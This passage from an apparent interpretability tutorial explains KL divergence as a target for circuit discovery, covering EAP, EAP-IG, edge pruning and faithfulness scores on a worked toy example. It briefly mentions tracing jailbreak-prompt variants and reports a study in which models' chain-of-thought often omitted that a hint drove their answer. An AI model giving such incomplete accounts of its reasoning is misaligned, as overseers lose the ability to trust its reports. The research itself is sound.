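The variants probably helped, because on those the model usually answered safely, the first words of a safe answer should have been among the five most likely tokens, and neurons that promoted them could get credit. Tracing variants is therefore another way to include a suppressed answer in the target tokens. The experiment doesn't show that the jailbreak prompt alone would have led to the same neurons.

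### Several answers in one graph

Weighting tokens by probability gives the most likely token the most influence over which features remain after pruning. On the Georgia question, "Georgia" would count almost twice as much as "Atlanta". The pruned graph would probably mix features that lead to each token, with more for "Georgia", and a reader could mistake the mixture for a single line of reasoning.

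To avoid this, the researcher can rank and prune the features separately for each answer. The library's table of direct effects already has a row for each output node, so this needs no new backward passes unless the limit on traced features left some out. In the example, f2 has 80% of the influence on A and f4 has 89% of the influence on C, so at the default threshold A's graph keeps only f2 and C's graph keeps only f4. The joint graph kept f2 and f1 but dropped f4, the main influence on C.

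This improvement comes from a calculation with only four features. On a real prompt, separate graphs may share most of their features and take much longer to read while adding little. A graph of the difference between the two leading answers is shorter and explains why one ranked above the other, but it omits whatever made both likely.

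## What does KL divergence to the clean output measure?

A token set leaves out everything beyond its cutoff, as it did with D in the four-token example. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, covers the whole vocabulary. It compares the model's output in the clean run with its output after an ablation or a patch. With p for the clean distribution and q for the distribution after the intervention,

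KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Each term is the fall in one token's log-probability, weighted by that token's clean probability. Tokens that gain probability contribute negative terms, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

### The two directions

KL(p‖q) is large when a token that was likely in the clean run becomes unlikely. KL(q‖p) uses the new probabilities as weights, so it is large when a token that was unlikely in the clean run becomes likely.

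The same contrast matters in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher. According to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), minimising KL(teacher‖student) pushes the student to cover every token the teacher rates as likely, which may spread the student's probability too widely. Minimising KL(student‖teacher) tends to concentrate that probability on one likely answer. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) adds that KL(student‖teacher) heavily penalises a student for putting probability where the teacher has none.

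Removing f4 in the four-token example gives a KL(p‖q) of 0.374, mostly from C's loss of probability, and a KL(q‖p) of 0.413, mostly from D's gain. Removing f2 gives 0.382 and 0.345, respectively, so f2 ranks above f4 under KL(p‖q) but below it under KL(q‖p).

Studies of circuits usually put the full model's output first in the KL divergence and the circuit's output second. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) write the circuit first in *Circuit Compositions*, but then replace KL with the simpler cross-entropy loss on the grounds that the full model's output is fixed. This replacement is valid only when the full model comes first, so they probably trained with the usual order.

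### What happens when a feature is removed

Suppose a feature adds c(t) to the logit of each token t. Removing it multiplies each exponential in the softmax by e^(−c(t)), so the new probabilities are

q(t) = p(t) e^(−c(t)) / Σ p(s) e^(−c(s)).

The log-ratio of the old probability to the new one is then c(t) + log Σ p(s) e^(−c(s)). Averaging this over the clean distribution gives

KL(p‖q) = log Σ p(t) e^(−c(t)) + Σ p(t) c(t).

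This formula is exact for any change to the logits. *SoftWater* (2026) derives it for changes caused by storing a model's weights at lower precision.

When c is small, e^(−c) is close to 1 − c + c²/2, and log(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. Substituting both makes the first-order terms cancel, which leaves

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ [Σ p(t) c(t)² − (Σ p(t) c(t))²].

The bracket is the variance of c under the clean distribution. KL therefore depends on how unevenly a feature affects the tokens, with likely tokens weighted more heavily. Because the first-order terms cancel, the gradient of KL at the clean output is zero, which is a serious obstacle for gradient-based attribution.

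He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, tested the approximation by removing an attention layer from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Half the variance of the logit changes closely followed the true KL from one generated token to the next. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives the same approximation for a small change to a model's hidden state. In a real model, removing a feature also changes later features, so c has to be the total change in the logits, not just the feature's direct contribution.

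The table applies both formulas to the four features. Its last two columns show each feature's gradient credit for log p(A), from the first section, and how much log p(A) actually falls when that feature is removed.

| Feature | KL | Half the variance | Gradient credit for log p(A) | Actual fall in log p(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| f2 | 0.382 | 0.380 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
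| f3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f4 | 0.374 | 0.380 | −0.20 | 0.17 |

Like A's mean-centred logit, KL gives f3 a score of zero. But KL gives f4 nearly the same score as f2, while the mean-centred logit gives f4 no credit. Feature f1 scores low because it affects A, B and C equally, and together they hold 95% of the probability.

Removing f4 also lowers a log-probability target, log p(A), by 0.17, although f4's gradient credit is negative. An identity in *DV-Lens* (2026) explains the mismatch. The fall in a token's log-probability equals a linear term, which here is the gradient credit, plus KL(p‖q), which is the part of the fall that the gradient credit leaves out. For f4, the fall is −0.20 + 0.374, or about 0.17.

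### The case for KL in circuit discovery

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses KL as the default measure in an algorithm called ACDC. ACDC starts with the full model as a graph of attention heads and MLPs and works back from the output. At each step it replaces the signal along one edge with its value from a corrupted run. If this raises the average KL between the full model and the remaining graph by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

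One reason to use KL is that, unlike a logit difference, it doesn't require choosing an answer. The reference is the model's own clean output, so KL works for any next-token prediction, including the end year of a war, where dozens of answers are valid.

KL also prevents a circuit from scoring better than the full model. A circuit that omits the heads that make the right answer less likely can have a larger logit difference than the full model. When Conmy and colleagues had an early version of ACDC maximise the logit difference on the task of choosing between "John" and "Mary", the value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, compared with 3.55 for the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. KL counts any departure from the full model's output as an error, whether it makes the right answer less likely or more likely.

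An alternative is to keep the task score but measure the distance between the model's score and the circuit's. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) lists this distance and KL as two possible measures of faithfulness. The distance also penalises overshooting, but two very different distributions can have the same logit difference. When Conmy and colleagues tried to match the model's score this way, ACDC became unstable. They call KL the "least flawed" of the metrics they tried, and report that it was fairly effective on every task except one, in which a small model fills in the documentation of a Python function.

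### Small effects and the threshold

KL only partly solved the problem of harmful heads, since Conmy and colleagues still had to set the threshold very low to recover them. One possible reason, based on the variance formula, is that halving a feature's effect on the logits cuts its KL to about a quarter, so a threshold can easily remove components with modest effects.

Suppose ten identical features replaced f2, each adding 0.1 to A's logit and −0.1 to B's. Removing one of them would give a KL of 0.004, about a hundredth of f2's score. If ACDC removed them one after another, the first three removals would raise KL by 0.004, 0.012 and 0.020, and the fourth by 0.027. With a threshold of 0.025, ACDC would discard the first three features it tested and keep the other seven, although all ten do the same thing. The order of testing alone would determine which ones it kept. Conmy and colleagues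 found in one experiment that the order did affect the result.

### Sign, tokens and unrelated changes

KL is never negative, so a KL score alone doesn't show whether a feature supports or opposes the model's top answer, A. Suppose a feature adds −1 to A's logit and 1 to B's, the reverse of f2. Removing it raises A's probability from 0.50 to 0.81, whereas removing f2 lowers it to 0.15. Their KL scores are 0.313 and 0.382, and the variance approximation gives 0.380 for both.

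The total also doesn't show which tokens' probabilities changed. Features f2 and f4 have nearly equal scores, but f2 shifts probability from B to A, while f4 mainly shifts it from D to C. The individual terms of the sum show the difference. For f4, the terms for A, B, C and D are 0.09, 0.05, 0.33 and −0.09, so C's loss of probability stands out. Saving the largest terms along with the total adds almost no overhead.

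The remaining problem is that KL measures every change in the output, including those unrelated to the behaviour under study. A feature that determines whether the model begins its answer with "The" could score higher than one that determines which answer it gives.

He and colleagues found a clear case of this when they removed eight attention layers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and gave it multiple-choice questions. The letters of the answer options were usually not among the most likely next tokens. Removing the layers changed the probabilities of the most likely tokens a great deal, but the best-scoring option often stayed the same. KL would be large even where the model's choice of answer had not changed.

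A researcher interested only in the options could rescale their probabilities to sum to one and calculate KL over those tokens alone. But the researcher would then have to choose tokens, which KL was meant to avoid. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends KL for comparing full outputs, and suggests calculating several metrics for each experiment, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. When the metrics disagree, its authors trust the logit difference most.

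### Confident predictions

KL also depends on how concentrated the clean distribution is. Suppose A has a probability of 0.96, and B, C and D share the other 0.04 in the same proportions as before. If the features add exactly what they did before, f2's score falls from 0.382 to 0.102 and f4's from 0.374 to 0.031, because there is less probability for them to move.

Large interventions can instead produce very large scores. If a patch lowered A's probability from 0.96 to 0.001, A's term alone would be 6.6. On confident predictions, most interventions therefore have tiny scores, and the few that change the answer can dominate an average over many prompts.

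Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, encountered a problem with KL when they studied whether a model's answer depends on its chain-of-thought reasoning, the text it writes before answering, or comes straight from the prompt. For one measure, they block the answer's access to the prompt and calculate the KL from the normal answer distribution. A large value is supposed to mean that the model bypasses its own reasoning.

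In a test on a model trained to repair faulty code, whose answers had become almost certain, the KL varied strongly with the entropy of the answer distribution (how spread out it is), sometimes rising and sometimes falling as entropy increased. A high KL could therefore reflect the model's confidence rather than a shortcut. A gradient-based measure varied much more smoothly over the same range.

Another of their measures blocks access to the reasoning instead, so a large KL should mean that the model depends on its reasoning. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Four other language models judged whether the use of the hint was stated in the reasoning, which it was in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen's reasoning was more honest, but its KL was smaller, so KL ranked the two models in the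 wrong order.

Jia and colleagues attribute this to an unexplained bias in the measure. One possible explanation is that if a model can find the answer from the prompt alone, its output changes little when its reasoning is removed, even if it normally uses that reasoning. The test also compared only two models, and admitting to a hint is not quite the same as depending on the reasoning. Still, the result is a good reason not to compare raw KL values between models. Jia and colleagues keep KL as a secondary measure, useful mainly when a model's weights or gradients are unavailable.

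### Bounded and rescaled scores

*Jensen–Shannon divergence* removes the problem of unlimited scores. It compares p and q with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. *Belief-Trajectory Energy* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how predictions change from layer to layer, shows that for small changes it is about one eighth of the variance of c. In the example, f1, f2 and f4 score 0.009, 0.087 and 0.086, and f3 again scores zero.

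Mondorf and colleagues chose Jensen–Shannon divergence because KL has no upper limit, which makes it unsuitable for comparing tasks. They rescaled Jensen–Shannon divergence to run from 0 to 1 and defined faithfulness as one minus the rescaled value. But the upper limit helps only with large changes. For small changes, Jensen–Shannon divergence is roughly a quarter of KL, so it shrinks in the same way when the model is confident.

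Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, instead divides by the damage done when nothing of the circuit is left:

faithfulness = 1 − KL/KL_cut,

where KL_cut is the divergence after every edge in the model has been cut, meaning that its signal comes from the corrupted run. A perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. A circuit can score below 0 if it matches the model less well than an empty one does. Khadka uses this score for every behaviour, including those that other researchers measure with logit or probability differences.

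To apply the score to the example, suppose the four features are the only parts a circuit can keep or drop. Removing all of them gives a KL_cut of 1.06. A circuit that leaves out only f1 scores 0.97. Leaving out only f2 gives 0.64, only f3 gives 1, and only f4 gives 0.65. The KL values from removing each feature alone add up to 0.79, not 1.06, so they can't serve as shares of a total the way contributions to a logit can.

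The score also depends on the corrupted prompt. If a different corruption raised KL_cut to 5, a circuit with a KL of 0.374 would score 0.93 instead of 0.65, although it would match the clean output no better. Scores also still differ between behaviours. Khadka searched for circuits among the 3,000 highest-ranked of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. Keeping all 3,000 gave a faithfulness of 0.95 to 0.98 on prompts about the end year of a war, but only 0.85 to 0.92 on the Python documentation task. Khadka set a separate target for each behaviour because a single target would have been too easy for some and impossible for others.

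## Why does the gradient of KL divergence vanish, and what gets round it?

Before any intervention, the KL divergence from the clean output is zero, and no intervention can lower it. The divergence is therefore at a minimum, where its gradient is zero. Fast attribution methods often take the gradient at this point.

The derivation takes two lines. Let p be the clean distribution, and let q be the distribution given by the current logits z(t). Since log q(t) = z(t) − log Σ exp z(s),

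KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log p(t) − Σ p(t) z(t) + log Σ exp z(s).

The first term doesn't depend on the current logits. Differentiating the other two gives

∂KL/∂z(t) = q(t) − p(t).

The gradient lists how much probability each token has gained. At the clean output q equals p, so every entry is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to any internal activation is a weighted sum of these entries, so it is also zero, however strongly that activation affects the logits. Rounding errors may turn some of the zeros into tiny numbers, but ranking components by those numbers would be meaningless.

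Switching to KL(q‖p), Jensen–Shannon divergence or the squared distance between two scores doesn't help, because each also has its minimum at the clean output, where its gradient vanishes.

### Edge attribution patching

*Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) proposed a fast way to estimate the effect of patching an activation. The method multiplies the difference between the activation's clean and corrupted values by the gradient of the metric. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this to the connections between components. Its algorithm, edge attribution patching (EAP), has four steps.

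1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run one backward pass from the metric on the clean run to get its gradient at every component's input.
3. Score the edge from component u to component v as (h′(u) − h(u)) · g(v), where h(u) and h′(u) are the clean and corrupted outputs of u, and g(v) is the gradient at the input of v.
4. Average the scores over prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute values.

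Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. But if the metric is KL divergence, the gradient g(v) is zero for every v, so every edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues point this out and use task-specific metrics such as the logit difference instead.

### Why KL cannot be an output node

KL can't be used as an output node in attribution graphs for the same reason. An output node needs a fixed set of weights on the logits, and for KL these would be q − p. These weights are all zero on the clean prompt, so every edge into the node would also have a weight of zero.

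Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation factors makes the logits linear in the features, but this doesn't solve the problem because KL is a nonlinear function of the logits. A feature's score therefore isn't proportional to its effect, and the scores of several features don't sum to their combined effect.

### Measuring every component

The most reliable alternative is to skip the gradient and ablate or patch the components one at a time, as ACDC does with edges.

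Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for each component on each prompt. Nanda estimates that patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take about 30,000 times as much computation as attribution patching. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored up to 350,208 neurons on 1,000 prompts per task. Exact patching would have needed up to about 350 million forward passes per task. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, estimate that a full sweep of the largest models would take millions to billions of passes.

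Researchers often save time by measuring only the components with the largest gradient estimates. With KL at the clean output, all the estimates are zero, so researchers have to choose the components with another metric. Choosing them by A's logit minus B's would leave out f4, although f4 has nearly the largest KL.

On a single prompt, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) measures a sample of components exactly, then corrects the estimates for the rest by shifting them all by the sample's median error. For logit differences in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. With KL, the shift would give every unmeasured component the same score, so it could not rank them.

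For many prompts, Zhang and colleagues instead learn each component's average error from measurements on a few prompts. With KL, this would amount to using the component's average effect on those few prompts as its score on every prompt. When they tried this with logit differences, the error was 6 to 15 times larger than when they combined the measurements with gradients.

### The gradient at the corrupted end

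Nanda's original method takes the gradient on the corrupted run instead of the clean one. KL has a nonzero gradient there because q differs from p. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as EAP.

The removal of f2 shows what this slope measures. Suppose the logits move in a straight line as f2 is removed, and α is the share removed so far. If f2 adds c(t) to the logit of token t, the slope of KL at α is

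Σ (p(t) − q(t)) c(t),

where q is the distribution at that point on the line. Feature f2 adds 1 to A and subtracts 1 from B, so the slope is 0.20 − (q(A) − q(B)). With f2 fully present, q(A) − q(B) is 0.20 and the slope is zero. With f2 fully removed, A has a probability of 0.153 and B has 0.680, so the slope is 0.727. The true KL is 0.382.

On a straight line through the logits, the slope at the far end equals KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p). For f2, the slope is 0.382 + 0.345 = 0.727. The two divergences are nearly equal for small changes, so the slope is about twice the true KL. For larger changes, it can also rank features in a different order. Feature f4 gets 0.374 + 0.413 = 0.787, above f2, although f2 has the larger KL(p‖q).

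One variant averages the gradients at the clean and corrupted ends. The KL gradient is zero at the clean end, so the average is half the corrupted-end score, 0.363 for f2 and 0.393 for f4. These values are closer to the true ones, but halving the scores doesn't change their ranking, and the clean backward pass is wasted.

The example removes only f2, but a real corrupted run changes every component. The gradient in that run estimates the effect of restoring one component while the rest stay corrupted. A component that works only when others are intact may therefore get a low attribution score, even if removing it from the clean run would greatly damage the prediction.

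The corrupted run can also supply a direction for an attribution graph, with each token's logit weighted by p − q. These weights are fixed once both runs are complete, and they sum to zero, so adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the target. If q is the output without f2, the weights for A, B, C and D are 0.347, −0.380, 0.025 and 0.008, and the credits for f1 to f4 are −0.008, 0.727, 0 and 0.033. This target is linear in the logits and is no longer KL. The credits explain why the model's output differs from one particular alternative, so a different corrupted prompt would give different credits.

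### Averaging gradients along the path

The total rise in KL is the integral of its slope along the path from the clean to the corrupted state. Integrated gradients approximates this integral by averaging the gradient at several points. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combines it with EAP in a method called EAP-IG.

EAP-IG blends the two prompts' input embeddings, the vectors that represent their tokens at the start of the model. With e for the clean embeddings and e′ for the corrupted ones, step k of m uses the input e′ + (k/m)(e − e′). The model runs forwards and backwards on each blend, and the score of an edge is

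(h′(u) − h(u)) · (1/m) Σ g_k(v),

where g_k(v) is the gradient at the input of v in step k. The blended inputs generally produce outputs different from p, so KL has a nonzero gradient there. The exception is the last step. When k equals m, the input is the clean prompt and the gradient is zero again.

The table compares several ways of estimating KL for the four features.

| Feature | True KL | Clean end | Far end | Midpoint | EAP-IG's five-step sum | Five midpoints |
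|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| f2 | 0.382 | 0 | 0.727 | 0.392 | 0.309 | 0.382 |
| f3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f4 | 0.374 | 0 | 0.787 | 0.363 | 0.296 | 0.373 |

For f2, the five slopes in EAP-IG's sum are 0.606, 0.467, 0.314, 0.156 and 0, with an average of 0.309. The sum includes the clean end but not the corrupted end, so it is too low. For small changes, m steps recover (m − 1)/m of the true KL, which is 80% for five steps and 50% for two. With one step, EAP-IG is the same as EAP and gives zero.

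These numbers come from interpolating the logits in a straight line. EAP-IG instead interpolates the input embeddings, so the logits follow a curved path that depends on the whole network. The table therefore shows how the placement of the steps affects the result, but not how accurate EAP-IG is on a real model.

The shortfall rarely changes the ranking, because it shrinks all scores by a similar factor. It matters when a researcher compares scores with measured KL values or with scores from a different number of steps. Placing the five steps at the midpoints of five equal intervals removes almost all of the error without extra computation. A researcher who keeps the original placement can skip the last backward pass, since its result is known in advance.

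Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks. Two steps gave poor circuits on one task, while every larger number they tried gave similarly good circuits on all three. They chose five to leave a margin. In theory, five steps take five times as long as EAP. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured 1.6 seconds for EAP and 4.9 seconds for EAP-IG on GPT-2 small with 100 examples.

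### One component at a time, or all together

EAP-IG takes little compute because each step changes the whole input, so one backward pass per step gives the gradients for every edge. Integrating separately for each component would estimate the KL from patching that component alone, but would take far more compute. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for a single task.

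The two approaches also measure different things. On a shared path, a component's score depends on how the other components change along that path. If all four features in the example are removed together, exact integration gives f1 to f4 scores of 0.181, 0.334, 0 and 0.540. Unlike the separate KL values, these scores add up to 1.055, the KL from removing all four.

Feature f1's score is more than five times its separate value of 0.032. As the other features disappear, D's probability rises from 0.05 towards 0.50, and it then matters much more that f1 favours A, B and C over D. Feature f4 now ranks well above f2 for a similar reason. These scores are a fair way to divide the total change, but a poor guide to the effect of removing a single feature.

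Another variant interpolates the activations themselves. The exact version needs a separate set of runs for each layer, so the compute required grows with the depth of the model. Hanna and colleagues found that it worked about as well as interpolating the inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2025) compared four versions of EAP, including both kinds of interpolation, and found that none consistently produced more stable circuits when the data and settings varied. Averaging gradients gets round the zero gradient, but the scores can still depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

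### How many steps are enough?

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) shows that the number of steps can affect a conclusion. The team trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters, such as which hotel to book. Each character had hidden preferences over five attributes. The team then asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, which it had never been trained to report. Only some versions of the model reported their weights accurately.

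Atkinson and colleagues wanted to know whether the accurate models used the same internal parts to choose and to report. They stored each character's preferences in an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, and scored the adapter's parts on both tasks. Their target was the KL divergence from the model's output with the full adapter to its output with the adapter scaled down. For a choice, they measured it at the one position that predicts "A" or "B". For a report, they averaged it over the positions that predict the digits of the five numbers, including the position after each number, where the model either adds a digit or stops.

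Their path differs from EAP-IG's because they kept the prompt fixed and scaled the adapter's outputs from zero to full strength. They took gradients at the midpoints of equal intervals, so they never took one at full strength, where it would have been zero.

They then calculated the cosine similarity between each model's scores on the two tasks. With seven steps, the average was 0.34 for 32 accurate models and 0.08 for 32 inaccurate ones, a gap of 0.26. The table shows how the gap changed with the number of steps.

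| Steps | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 |

With three steps or fewer, the team would have found a gap less than half as large, and with one step they could not have ruled out a gap of zero. Two and three steps gave the same gap, so stopping once an extra step made no difference would have misled them. In the four-token example, a single midpoint was within 10% of the true KL for every feature, so the path is evidently much more curved in a real model. The gap was still shrinking slightly at seven steps, so a run with twenty or more would have been a useful check.

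Atkinson and colleagues tested the scores by intervention. They switched on only the adapter matrices that ranked highest on one task and measured, again with KL, how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given share of the effect.

### Using the curvature as a score

Where the gradient of KL divergence is zero, we can measure its curvature instead. This second-order term equals half the variance of a feature's effects on the logits. In a real model, the difficulty is finding each component's total effect on the logits.

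Zhang and Wang use second derivatives to correct attribution patching. If δ is the change in an activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, they add ½ δᵀHδ to the gradient estimate. They compute Hδ by differentiating the gradient once more, without building H. On a 410-million-parameter model, this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on logits, probabilities and related single-token metrics, but not on KL. The gradient estimate for KL is zero, so the correction would be the whole score. To save time, they normally apply the correction only where the second-order term is large relative to the gradient estimate. Under this rule, an estimate of zero always counts as unreliable, so every component would need the correction with KL.

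If a single calculation moves all components together, each component's score also includes the overlap between its effects and those of the other components. In the example, f2 would get 0.365 instead of 0.380 and f4 would get 0.415, so f4 would rank first. Keeping the components separate avoids this but requires a calculation for each one.

The correction also works poorly for large patches. On the task of choosing between two names, a single correction raised the error for the 410-million-parameter model from 22% to 47%, because the metric's curvature changed too much over the patch. Splitting the patch into five smaller ones reduced the error to 18%, but took ten backward passes instead of two.

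### Learning which edges to keep

KL can also serve as a training loss. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives every edge a mask between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 passes on the clean signal, a mask of 0 passes on the corrupted one, and values in between mix the two. Training adjusts the masks and keeps the model's weights fixed.

The objective is to minimise the average KL(full model‖circuit) while removing at least a chosen share of the edges. In practice, the loss is the KL plus a penalty:

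loss = KL + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Here, s is the share of edges removed so far, and t is a target that rises during training. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ also change to keep s close to t. When training ends, edges with masks above a threshold such as 0.5 form the circuit.

When every mask is 1, the KL term has no gradient, just as in EAP, but the penalty does, and it lowers the masks. Once the output has moved away from p, the KL gradient is no longer zero and counteracts the penalty on the edges that matter. Because the masks change together, training can also account for edges that compensate for one another, which scoring each edge separately cannot do.

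This method needs a separate training run for each task, and it uses extra memory because each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs. Bhaskar and colleagues still applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, by spreading the training over several GPUs.

The result is a list of edges to keep, with no measure of how much each one contributes. Exact patching can measure those contributions afterwards. The CodeLlama circuits contained about 0.04% of the edges, or roughly 1,550, so measuring the KL for each of them would take about 1,550 forward passes per prompt, instead of 3.88 million for all the edges.

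## Do circuits found with KL divergence explain the model better?

Researchers who compare circuits need an output target both to find each circuit and to score it, and they can use KL divergence for either. In small models, circuits found with KL have usually scored about as well as circuits found with a task-specific target, and sometimes better, even when scored on the task-specific target. This is good evidence that KL works as a search target, but weaker evidence that it leads to better explanations, because a circuit can score well without containing the mechanism the model uses.

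### Six tasks on GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues ran an early comparison in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Three of their six tasks use a logit difference: choosing between two names (indirect object identification), choosing "he" or "she" after a profession, and naming a capital's country. The other three use a probability difference, the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. In these, the model gives the end year of a war, a verb that agrees with its subject, or the category a word belongs to (hypernymy). A typical hypernymy prompt is "diamonds, and other", which the model should continue with "gems".

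The team scored the edges of GPT-2 small by exact patching and by EAP-IG, which averages gradients between the corrupted and the clean prompt. They ran each method with the task metric and again with KL. They also ran EAP, which takes a single gradient at the clean prompt, with the task metric alone. From each set of scores they built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if no smaller circuit was faithful. They then measured

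faithfulness = (m − b′)/(b − b′),

where m is the circuit's value on the task metric, and b and b′ are the full model's values on the clean and corrupted prompts. The KL circuits therefore had to preserve a quantity that had played no part in choosing them.

On indirect object identification, the EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off near 0.6 when the target was the logit difference, while exact patching soon passed 0.8. With KL divergence as the target, the gradient-based circuits did not fall behind exact patching in this way. This favours KL only if the gradient-based circuits improved, since the gap would also close if exact patching got worse.

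Circuit size is clearer evidence. For a later experiment, Hanna and colleagues picked the smallest circuit on each task with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. All of these came from exact patching or EAP-IG with KL, and none from EAP-IG with the task metric.

On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL found a fully faithful circuit within 2,000 edges, while EAP's circuit at that size was only halfway to full faithfulness. Exact patching also did worse than EAP-IG, even though EAP-IG approximates its scores. Hanna and colleagues warned that the KL circuit might have scored so well because it lacked important heads that work against the right answer.

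The model's probability difference on this task was 0.21 on clean prompts and −0.07 on corrupted ones. Suppose a circuit lacks helpful heads that would add 0.05 and harmful heads that would subtract 0.05. The omissions cancel, so the circuit still reaches 0.21 and its faithfulness is 1.

The team repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, with 100 examples per task and without exact patching. EAP-IG again beat EAP wherever the methods clearly differed. This is stronger evidence for averaging gradients than for any particular target.

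### Twelve tasks on two small models

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, used EAP-IG with KL as a baseline for their new method. They tested twelve tasks on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which have 144 attention heads each. They ranked the heads with each method and replaced the activations of the top-ranked heads with corrupted ones. They again evaluated with the task metric, measuring how much of the logit or probability difference remained. With a good ranking, the remaining share falls quickly from 1 towards 0 as more heads are corrupted.

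EAP-IG gave similar results with KL and with the task metric. On three GPT-2 tasks, about pronouns, prices and professions, both versions brought the share down to 0.2 after roughly 5 to 15 heads. On three Pythia tasks about gender and professions, both reached the floor after about 20 heads. Zhang and colleagues plot these scores as curves, so small differences between the versions are hard to measure. The test covers only attention heads, and on two GPT-2 tasks about verb agreement, a quarter to a third of the effect remained under every method that worked at all. The MLPs probably account for much of the remaining effect.

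They also checked how well each method ranked the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand for indirect object identification. Their measure, average precision, is 1 if all 26 rank above the other 118 heads, and about 0.18 for a random ranking. EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG scored between 0.86 and 0.89, so the choice of target made little difference here too.

However, finding known heads does not guarantee a working circuit, because one missing connection can disable everything that depends on it. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the hand-identified components for this task had a faithfulness of zero.

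### Whether KL overlooks harmful heads

*Beyond Patching* repeats the warning about harmful heads and explains that KL does not distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. This explanation seems incomplete, because exact patching gives both harmful and helpful heads positive KL scores.

EAP-IG can even give the two kinds of head opposite signs, because it corrupts the whole prompt at once. In the four-token example, removing all four features lowers A's probability from 0.50 to 0.09 and raises B's from 0.30 to 0.40. Suppose another component subtracts 1 from A's logit and adds 1 to B's. Once the four features are gone, removing this component too would bring the output closer to the clean one, and the slope of KL is −0.51. A component with the opposite effects would have a slope of +0.51.

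Hanna and colleagues ranked edges by absolute score, so a negative sign would not have excluded a harmful head. If their hypernymy circuit did omit such heads, the more likely reason is that the heads' scores were too small. To test this, one could add the heads with the largest harmful effects back to the circuit and check whether its output moves closer to the full model's.

### Using KL both to find and to score

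A circuit chosen for its low KL has an advantage over circuits chosen in other ways when they are all scored by KL. In Khadka's study, for example, an agent learns to remove edges from GPT-2 small, and its reward depends on the same KL-based faithfulness score that Khadka uses to evaluate the finished circuits. A high score shows that the agent learned its task, but not that KL was a better target than the logit difference.

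The four-token example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a circuit has room for f2 or f4, but not both, and the researcher uses KL(q‖p). Leaving out f2 gives a divergence of 0.345 and leaving out f4 gives 0.413, so the search leaves out f2. Scoring by the same measure confirms that choice. But leaving out f2 changes the top answer from A to B, while leaving out f4 keeps it at A.

Testing on new prompts does not remove this advantage, since the scoring would still reward the same property. The logit difference has the same advantage when it is used both to find and to score a circuit. The scoring in both *Have Faith in Faithfulness* and *Beyond Patching* therefore favoured the task metric, which makes KL's results there more convincing.

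### KL as the judge

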